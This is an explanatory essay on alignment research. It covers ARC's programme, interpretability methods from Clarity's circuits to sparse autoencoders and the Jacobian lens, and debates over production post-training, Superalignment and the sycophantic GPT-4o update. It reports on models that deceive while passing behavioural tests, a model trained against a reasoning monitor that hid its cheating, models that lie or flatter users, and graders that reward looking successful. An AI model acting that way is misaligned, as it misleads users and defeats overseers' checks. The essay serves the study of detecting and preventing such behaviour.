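ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder, because correlations that the current algorithm ignores can become important during training.

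Watching the training may also be necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless, much as a judge in a debate cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. ARC therefore wants to record structure as it forms during training. It would accept an explanation that took as much computation as the training itself, a much looser limit than the one in the 2021 report.

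The 2026 account acknowledges other gaps. ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate, and the author thinks continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". ARC's researchers have spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. They have also neglected what behaviour to reward, and would need some way to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better.

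Christiano divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through gradient descent, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut a 20% risk of AI takeover to 19.6%. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

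## The case for reading the network: from the Clarity team to transformer circuits

ARC has tested its ideas mostly on small networks with random weights. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, studies trained networks and wants explanations that people can read. His field is called mechanistic interpretability.

In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares reading a network to reverse engineering software. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary file that only a machine can read. Training produces something like the binary file, a huge list of numbers, without anyone having written the source code. Olah wants to work backward from those numbers to something like source code. A colleague of many years once told him that all interpretability research was obviously bullshit. Olah suspects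 that any interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the large program at the core of many operating systems, but he objects to treating "extremely difficult" as "impossible".

### Evidence that training did not select

Interpretability matters for safety because a model that behaves well may be trustworthy, or it may have learned what its judges want to see. Better judges do not remove this ambiguity. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) predicts that if the company's research on scalable oversight succeeds, the resulting models will appear aligned even on very hard tests. That could mean that alignment is easy, or that the models are "playing along". Anthropic thought it would be nearly impossible to distinguish these cases by other methods, and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

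Even a mediocre internal check is valuable if it helps distinguish honest models from deceptive ones when both pass every behavioural test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. Passing the behavioural tests leaves that estimate at 10%. If an internal check flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones, the estimate rises to 64% when the check flags the model and falls to about 2% when it doesn't.

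In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares behavioural tests for deception to asking a man whether he is a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. He wants developers to treat RLHF and scalable oversight as the training set and interpretability as a test set kept out of training.

The internal evidence is independent because ordinary training rewards outputs. Training adjusts every weight, so it shapes a network's internals as much as its outputs, but it puts no direct pressure on the network to look innocent to someone reading its activations. Amodei therefore warns developers against training production models on what the tools report, and against consulting the tools too often. In the example, suppose the developer retrains after each alarm, every new version is still deceptive, and the check has an independent 20% chance of missing it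 each time. The chance that at least one deceptive version passes within ten attempts is 89%.

Nobody knows the real detection and false-alarm rates, because researchers have no collection of naturally deceptive models to test on. They mostly use models deliberately trained to hide something. The independence argument shows that a working internal check would be worth having, but researchers still have to find out whether they can build one.

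Researchers can use interpretability without abandoning RLHF. Amodei wants to use it to examine what RLHF produces, much as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic likewise calls methods for training better models a "blue team" and methods for finding out whether they work a "red team".

### The Clarity team

Olah began this research at Google and continued it at OpenAI, where his group took the name Clarity. The group mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained by Google researchers. The group's *Zoom In* (2020) made three claims specific enough to test: that networks contain features, which stand for identifiable things such as a curve or a wheel; that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those trained on different data.

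In an image network, the weights between two neurons form a small grid, because the effect of one neuron on the other depends on where in the picture each pattern appears. The grid is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons detect. In one circuit, once researchers had identified the neurons for windows and wheels, they could see that the car neuron responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Other neurons combine a dog's head with its neck, if the head is on the correct side.

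To find out what a neuron responds to, the team often started with an image of random noise and adjusted it until the neuron fired strongly. Olah treats the resulting pictures as helpful variable names rather than proof. The evidence for curve detectors is much stronger. The team devoted two papers to them and eventually used their understanding of the circuit to write all its weights by hand. Few later interpretability results have evidence this strong.

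The Clarity team's work was still coming out after Olah left. In March 2021, Axios' *Seeing like an AI* reported that the team had found "multimodal" neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose vision system. Such a neuron can respond to a photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and his written name.

By then, Olah was at Anthropic, and Shan Carter, who had also worked on *Zoom In*, later joined him there. Several members of the team stayed at OpenAI, but Jacob Hilton wrote in 2022 that most of them had stopped working on interpretability.

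OpenAI took up interpretability again under Jan Leike. In 2023, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, two of the Clarity researchers who had stayed at OpenAI, worked with Leike, Jeff Wu and others on using GPT-4 to write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2. A year later, an overlapping group extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. Wu, who was now leading OpenAI's interpretability research, had been second author of the InstructGPT paper and had helped put RLHF into the company's product. He later moved to Anthropic and co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). His co-authors included Stephen Casper, who led the survey of RLHF's limits.

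### From images to language

After leaving OpenAI, Olah and Amodei made interpretability central to Anthropic and applied it to language models. The company's founders expected language models to keep improving as they grew, and believed that many of the most serious safety problems would appear only in systems close to human level. Explaining how InceptionV1 recognises a car would not help much with a language model that might deceive its users.

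After the change, the team could no longer use some of its tools, because the transformers behind language models work differently from image networks. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it, so a component can pass information directly to another many layers later. Transformers also have attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and the team had no established method for interpreting them.

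Anthropic published its mathematical framework for transformer circuits in December 2021. Each attention head determines which earlier positions to take information from and, separately, what to copy from them. If researchers hold the choice of positions fixed, attention becomes linear, so a model made only of attention heads is a sum of separate paths from input to output. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has one path that skips all the heads, 24 that pass through a single head and 144 that pass through one head in each layer. Researchers can look through these 169 paths to find the important ones.

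The same count for a model the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads each, gives roughly $10^{190}$ paths. The framework also left out the layers of ordinary neurons that sit between the attention layers and hold most of a normal transformer's parameters. It gave researchers a vocabulary and some complete examples, but nobody could apply it directly to a commercial model.

### Induction heads

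The most important discovery in the two-layer models was the induction head. Suppose a story introduces a character called Quillfeather, and the model reads the name as two tokens, "Quill" and "feather". The next time "Quill" appears, the model should predict "feather", although it has never seen the name before. Two heads make this possible:

1. A head in the first layer records, at each position, which token came just before. The position of "feather" now carries the information that it followed "Quill".
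2. At the second "Quill", a head in the next layer searches for a position that followed "Quill". It finds "feather" and raises the probability of that token.

The second head, the induction head, depends on information from the first, so a model needs at least two layers to form this circuit.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. The heads form during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply and the curve of the model's errors shows a bump. Olah says he has seen this bump in every transformer with enough layers.

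The researchers then removed the heads from small attention-only models, and much of the in-context learning disappeared. For large, complete models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together. Large models also contain heads that seem to match looser patterns, such as a word and its translation, and these may account for some of the ability. Anthropic later wrote that the mechanism "seems to drive a significant fraction" of in-context learning.

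The field had started with single neurons, so finding a mechanism that affects a whole training curve was encouraging. But copying a name is easy to describe in advance, whereas researchers looking for deception would have to recognise a mechanism whose form they did not know.

### Superposition

Amodei recalls that the team quickly found a few neurons in language models that each stood for a single word or concept, but that the vast majority responded to a mixture of unrelated things. The team explained this by superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons. The idea was older, and the Clarity team had suspected superposition in vision models, but the problem was much worse in language models.

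The geometry is easiest to see with three features and two neurons. Give each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If only feature 1 is present, the neurons hold $(1, 0)$. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the neurons' values with that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network recovers 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly.

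If features 1 and 2 are both present, the neurons hold $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the network outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three features. These are the right features, but at half their strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the network outputs 0 for each.

The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in about 5% of the cases where at least one is. This rises to 57% if each is present half the time. Most concepts are rare, since very little text is about any particular bridge or protein.

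The example also shows why single neurons are confusing. The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3. Someone studying either neuron alone would not find a feature.

In Anthropic's 2022 paper on toy models, researchers trained small networks to store and recover features they had defined themselves. When many features were present at once, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions. As the researchers made the features rarer, the networks stored more, eventually five in two dimensions. The features often formed regular geometric shapes.

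These results prove that superposition can happen in networks whose features are known. Nobody has a list of the features in a real model, and Olah admits that he has no compelling general definition of a feature. He said that interpretability's value for safety would largely "rise or fall" on this problem. He argued that if researchers cannot separate the features, there may always be some unknown behaviour they have missed.

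### Sparse autoencoders

By 2023 Anthropic and other researchers had independently begun to separate features with sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing. An autoencoder is a second network that takes the first network's activity $x$, describes it in terms of a large set of learned directions $d_i$, and rebuilds it from that description. In a basic version, where each direction has length one, the rebuilt activity and the training loss are

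$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which cannot be negative, and $b$ is a constant. The first term of the loss penalises errors in reconstructing the activity. The second penalises descriptions that use many features, and $\lambda$ sets how strong that penalty is.

With the three directions from the earlier example, $x = (1, 0)$, $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the description $(1, 0, 0)$ rebuilds $x$ perfectly and has a penalty of 0.1. The description $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ also rebuilds $x$, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel, but it has a penalty of 0.25. Minimising the penalty therefore selects the description with one feature, which is the correct one.

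The penalty on feature strength also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are, because the description $(0.95, 0, 0)$ has a slightly lower loss (0.0975) than the correct one. OpenAI's 2024 version avoided this by capping the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength.

Anthropic's first large experiment used a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Arabic script. Most were much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the model was far too small to be useful, and critics could reasonably doubt that the method would work on a large one.

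In May 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, too many for people to inspect, so the researchers used an AI system to help describe them. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

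The results were also incomplete in several ways:

- **Reconstruction error.** The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, which could leave up to about a third unexplained. A feature that matters for safety might be in the missing part.
- **Unused features.** About 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a large sample of text, so roughly 12 million were in use. Amodei's figure of "over 30 million" features appears to count them all.
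- **Missing concepts.** Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, 34 million features would be about 3% of the total.

Researchers also choose the number of features in advance, and a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, so it is hard to say that any list of features is the one the model uses. Some researchers have since questioned whether sparse autoencoders are useful enough in practice to be worth the effort.

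### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. Its researchers trained a replacement for the model's neuron layers, built from features that people could interpret. For a given prompt, they held the attention patterns fixed, as in the 2021 framework, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to every later one. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

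Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce Austin. The correct answer alone would not reveal this intermediate step, because the model could have memorised the answer. The researchers then tested the graph by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. Other graphs indicated that a model chose the rhyme for a line of poetry before writing the line, and that it used some of the same features in several languages.

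These examples were among the successes, and the researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in predicted the same next word as the real model for only about half of a varied set of prompts. Where its activity differed from the real model's, the researchers added error terms to the graph to make up the difference, and a graph that depends heavily on those terms explains little. Even a successful graph covers a single prompt and doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did.

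Soon after these results, Amodei nonetheless wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems with its models by 2027. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, so by his own forecasts the tools could easily arrive after the systems they were needed for.

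### What a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues searched Anthropic's Claude models for internal activity that a model could put into words if asked. This is a much smaller target than every feature. They took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which a thought becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

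Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives: it records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ affects the final layer at the same position and every later one. They averaged this over 1,000 varied prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

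Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$, and then applying the model's usual step for turning its final layer into words, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activity tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging over contexts matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to mention a spider with whatever it was doing with spiders in that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication and treats every layer as if it were the last. It works reasonably well in late layers and poorly in early ones.

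At any moment, only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activity they can rebuild from such a small set. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer, yet interfering with it has large effects.

In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. After scaling the two parts to equal strength, they tried the swap with each. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

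The J-space also contains reasoning steps that the model never writes down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the lens, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

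Scientists outside Anthropic have begun to examine the result. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss how the result relates to the workspace theory they helped develop. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of Anthropic's researchers in May and June, and some of the reported findings came partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This is a useful check on the method, but a much weaker one than independently repeating the main experiments on Claude.

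The lens is attractive for safety because it takes only one matrix multiplication per layer and gives words that a person can read immediately, so developers could use it to flag suspicious transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues report that it picked up signs of hidden objectives in models that researchers had trained to have them.

The lens's independence from training is less clear, because it finds activity by its effect on what a model might say, and training a model's speech can change that activity. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this by interrupting Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asking it to reflect, and training it only on written reflections about ethical principles. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then appeared more often in the J-space during uninterrupted tasks. The model's average dishonesty score also fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it would admit to inventing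 a software bug. Removing the new ethical words from the J-space raised the score to 0.22.

In this case the words reflected a real change in behaviour. A developer still could not assume that a model with "honest" in its J-space was honest, because the experiment shows that training on text alone can put the word there.

The lens has other limitations. It shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", a hidden attempt to manipulate a model, appears as two separate words. It also does not show how concepts relate, so "user", "deceive" and "attacker" could describe a plan to deceive the user or a warning that an attacker is doing so. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones.

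The most serious limitation is that well-practised skills apparently bypass the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it often enough. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient to detect misalignment, and they recommend using it alongside other methods.

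## The case for staying in production training, and what leaving it cost

Gurnee and colleagues could test their lens on Claude because they worked for the company that trains it. Few outsiders have that access, and fewer can change how a company trains its models. Some safety researchers therefore want to work on production post-training, which turns a pretrained model into the product a company ships. They expect new problems to appear there first and argue that a safety method protects nobody until it works there. They also think that whoever runs this training largely decides the model's goals. If they are right, researchers who left this work for debate or interpretability gave up influence over the models people use.

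### Anthropic's laboratory

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early case for this approach in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic's first paper. They wanted a text assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task and asks when a request is unclear. An honest one gives accurate information with the right amount of confidence and does not mislead people about itself. A harmless one avoids abuse and discrimination, and refuses to help with dangerous acts.

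Earlier alignment researchers had mostly studied narrow systems, isolated sub-problems or theory, because no general and capable AI existed to experiment on. Askell and colleagues thought large language models were now general and capable enough for this, and wrote that if people can try to solve a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so".

Their simplest method involved no training. They put 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question, and the model continued in the same manner. They then trained a copy to behave that way without the samples. They also found that models learned more from ranking good answers above worse ones than from imitating good answers, which was a reason to try RLHF.

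Anthropic did so the following year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to talk to the assistant and choose the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations, contractors tried to provoke harmful replies. RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised those of the largest models. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted, and some versions of the assistant responded to sensitive questions with evasions or advice to seek professional help. A theorist could have predicted the conflict, but probably not these specific responses.

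Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, criticises this programme in *What just happened?* (2026). He points out that Anthropic was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, not repairing an existing one, and he finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the work was purely about safety, but it does not make the findings less useful, since other companies were soon training assistants in much the same way.

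### What researchers can learn from production

In 2026 Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that safety researchers should spend time helping to train production models, then return to research. *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, also discusses several experiments that show why the setting matters.

The American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to discuss topics that are politically sensitive in China. Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the retrained model began to censor itself again after quantisation, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Marks guesses that the change made by retraining was so fragile that rounding errors undid it. Anyone who tested only the full-precision model would have thought the retraining had worked.

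In a second case, readers could easily mistake a demonstration for a measurement. OpenAI researchers trained a model to avoid being flagged by a monitor that read its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat on coding tasks without mentioning it in that reasoning. Marks pointed out that this experiment, unlike another in the same paper, did not use a production setting. The researchers had made cheating very easy, and the monitor could see only the model's written reasoning, not its actions. A commenter who had given feedback on the paper disagreed with Marks and expected the same result with larger models, harder cheats and a better-informed monitor. An experiment could settle this, but the most convincing version would need a company's own models and training tasks.

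Marks's group has also trained models to admit when they have been dishonest. The models' average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training data. The training had almost no effect unless it included situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. Developers therefore have to find the situations in which their models lie, and Marks thinks models lie mainly because developers accidentally train them to. If so, the people who can inspect the training are best placed to find those situations.

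OpenAI has tried something similar inside ordinary training by asking models for a "confession" after a random share of their tasks. The confessions improved slightly. Marks suspects that the models became more thorough rather than more honest, because in the cases OpenAI examined, the model wasn't deliberately leaving anything out even before the training. OpenAI's researchers think honesty may have improved too.

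Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* blames much of today's misalignment on how companies grade tasks that are hard to check. The grading rewards models for looking successful, so they learn to do that. The essay adds that training a model to have a good character has not overcome this in practice. If that is right, some of the most useful safety work would be improving the grading, which is part of production training.

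Christiano makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks researchers learn which ideas are feasible by putting them into practice, and that Yudkowsky rejects plans as too complicated without that experience. Christiano says some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He also expects most effective safety work to happen on systems much closer to being dangerous, because researchers can properly study failures such as deceptive alignment only once models exhibit them.

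### Who chooses the goals

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that people could define "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" differently, and that whoever deployed an assistant would have to take responsibility for the definitions. Alignment researchers at Anthropic now develop methods, training environments and data for Claude, and work on the personality it should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he left a grant-maker in 2025 to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that describes how it should behave. He could not have helped to write the constitution from outside Anthropic, only criticised it.

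Ngo agrees that this is a position of power and thinks safety researchers have misused it. The 2022 paper's main examples of harm involve gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy" and giving opinions on gay marriage, which he sees as ideological control in the name of alignment. His description is incomplete, because Anthropic's contractors also tried to get the model's help with crimes such as robbing a bank. But his criticism supports the view that people who run production training can shape a model's values.

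The people who train a model have limited control over its values. Ngo also cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose stated preferences implied that it valued a Nigerian life about 20 times as much as an American one. He admits this is hard to trace to any person or technique. People in charge of training may shape a model's values partly by deciding which unintended results to look for.

### Who ran production training at OpenAI

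Safety researchers at OpenAI handed much of this work to others before they left. After the summarisation experiments of 2020, Christiano's team thought RLHF was ready for products, and the members who began applying it became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Leike took over the original team from Christiano. The two teams did not separate completely, since Christiano, Leike and Lowe are the last three names on the InstructGPT paper.

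ChatGPT came from another group, led by John Schulman. By 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. According to Ngo, Schulman argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, which persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". The team kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and RLHF but dropped the browsing, which was unreliable. ChatGPT also took ideas and techniques from InstructGPT.

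Much the same happened at DeepMind, where Geoffrey Irving helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said he expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo considers Sparrow important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main line of models.

Safety researchers therefore helped build the first assistants at all three companies. The claim that they left production training to others fits OpenAI better after 2022 than before, because the company then put its most ambitious alignment research in a separate team.

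### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use a great deal of compute to run and improve it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to the effort over the four years.

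That promise could mean different amounts of compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and doubled its supply every year. If the team got 20 units every year, its share would fall from 20% to 2.5% by the fourth year. If it got 20 units in total, spread evenly over the four years, its share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team received far less compute than OpenAI had promised, and that the company's leaders repeatedly rejected the team's requests for chips. The article relied on unnamed sources, but Leike had already said something similar in public. When he resigned that month, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time. He wanted the company to spend much more effort preparing for its next models, including on security, monitoring and alignment. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled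 for compute, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, moved its work into other research groups and put Schulman in charge of alignment.

When Schulman left in August, he praised the leaders' support for alignment research. His praise and Leike's complaint may both reflect what each man saw. Schulman had been running the post-training that ChatGPT depended on, while Leike's team was preparing for models that did not yet exist. A company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to give chips to the first kind of work. This supports staying close to production, but only up to a point, because Leike's researchers might have gained compute by joining the product teams but had less freedom to use it on problems several years away.

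OpenAI has since moved compute towards safety, after problems appeared in its own unreleased models. In August 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because those models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In the interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter thezvi, Altman said that OpenAI had shifted a lot of compute to alignment research and new monitoring systems, but he gave no percentage. The timing suggests that a problem in a model the company wanted to release increased the alignment budget more than a public promise had.

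### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Combined with other changes that had each looked useful alone, it weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

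A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.69. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a limited test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It launched the update because the evaluations and user test were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

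OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. This is the episode's best evidence for putting safety researchers into production, because someone in that role might have turned the research into a test before April. But people had noticed something wrong and OpenAI released the update anyway, so it also needed someone with the authority to stop a launch on a hunch. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the numbers looked good.

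*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* more simply blames training with the feedback buttons. It adds that even after the rollback, GPT-4o appears to have been a major driver of delusions and suicides among users. That is a critic's judgement, and individual cases are hard to attribute to a model. If it is right, withdrawing the update removed only the most obvious part of the problem.

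Ordinary commercial motives were enough to get the flattery fixed, because users were soon mocking it in public. Companies have less reason to check for milder flattery that users enjoy, so a safety researcher might be more useful there.

### The case for leaving it to others

In a 2022 discussion in Marks's shortform, one participant suggested letting capabilities researchers work out RLHF, since they needed it for their products anyway, so that safety researchers could study the problems it would not solve. The person who replied accepted this as a general rule, with exceptions for unusual projects that a company would not try by itself, such as Redwood Research's attempt to make a model's failures extremely rare.

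Safety researchers were scarce. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) generously estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked on technical AI safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 or more in machine learning. OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven members in a company of around 400. Moving three of them into production would have taken away almost half the team and barely enlarged the company's product effort.

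Ngo thinks production work crowded out the research it was supposed to prepare for. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a step towards better oversight, but Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says that neither got very far. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* similarly criticises companies for often putting alignment research straight into their next product. Staying can also be hard on the researchers. Irving, who eventually left for government, has said that he believed many of the arguments for safety work at AI companies but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

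Another participant in the 2022 discussion worried that RLHF would let any company remove the visible signs of misalignment without dealing with the causes. Christiano answers in his retrospective that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak judges, when they want to study the underlying problem. That is true of researchers who have the time and the models to do it, but a product team with a launch date has a stronger reason to stop once the visible signs are gone.

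Christiano also replied in 2022 that working on RLHF had taught many people at AI companies what the remaining problems were. He thought this made them more likely to work on those problems or to recognise someone else's solution. By this argument, safety researchers do not need to do all the production work, as long as the people who do it understand the remaining problems.

Rotating researchers through production training is a compromise between staying and leaving. If each researcher on a team spent three months a year there, the team would lose a quarter of its research time. The researchers would learn how the company trains its models in practice, and might contribute a useful test or two. But they would have less say than permanent staff, who usually decide which reward signals to use and whether to delay a launch.

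Anthropic's founders avoided the choice by setting up a company where safety researchers could run production training. Their example weakens any claim that the departures of 2020 and 2021 left the field without safety-minded people in charge of a major model, and any loss was at OpenAI.

### How anyone could tell

A company could test whether safety staff produce different models by giving two teams the same pretrained model, budget and deadline, putting safety researchers in charge of one team, and asking outsiders to examine the resulting models. No company has published such an experiment. Comparing Claude with ChatGPT is a poor substitute because they differ in data, size, customers and much else.

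The existing comparisons give little support to the idea that good motives are enough. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including two versions of Claude, and found sycophancy in all of them. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Anthropic's staff published on the problem about 18 months before the GPT-4o update, but their own models had it too.

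Ngo also compares ChatGPT with the chatbot that Microsoft released for Bing in 2023. He says that Microsoft's bot had not gone through RLHF, and that its often unhinged replies show how much the method helped. Even if he is right about the training, the comparison is evidence about the method, which a product team with no interest in safety could also have used.

Records of launch decisions could show how often safety staff objected, whether managers listened, and which objections turned out to be justified. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he thought the case against WebGPT on safety grounds was weak, and guessed that if it had been strong, people on the project such as Hilton would probably have changed its course. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is a rare public record of staff testers raising a concern before a launch and the company overruling them, but in it OpenAI does not identify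 the testers or say whether any of them worked on safety.

There is somewhat better evidence that safety-minded leaders can affect when a model comes out. Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and chose not to release it. Even Ngo credits the company for that decision. It delayed the public's first access to a capable chatbot but did not affect how Anthropic had trained the model.

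## Whether assisted judges keep up with stronger models

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling assume that people with AI help can judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers have been testing that assumption on language models since 2021. Help often improves judgement, but how much depends heavily on what the judge lacks and what the experimenters compare the help with.

### How to test a judge

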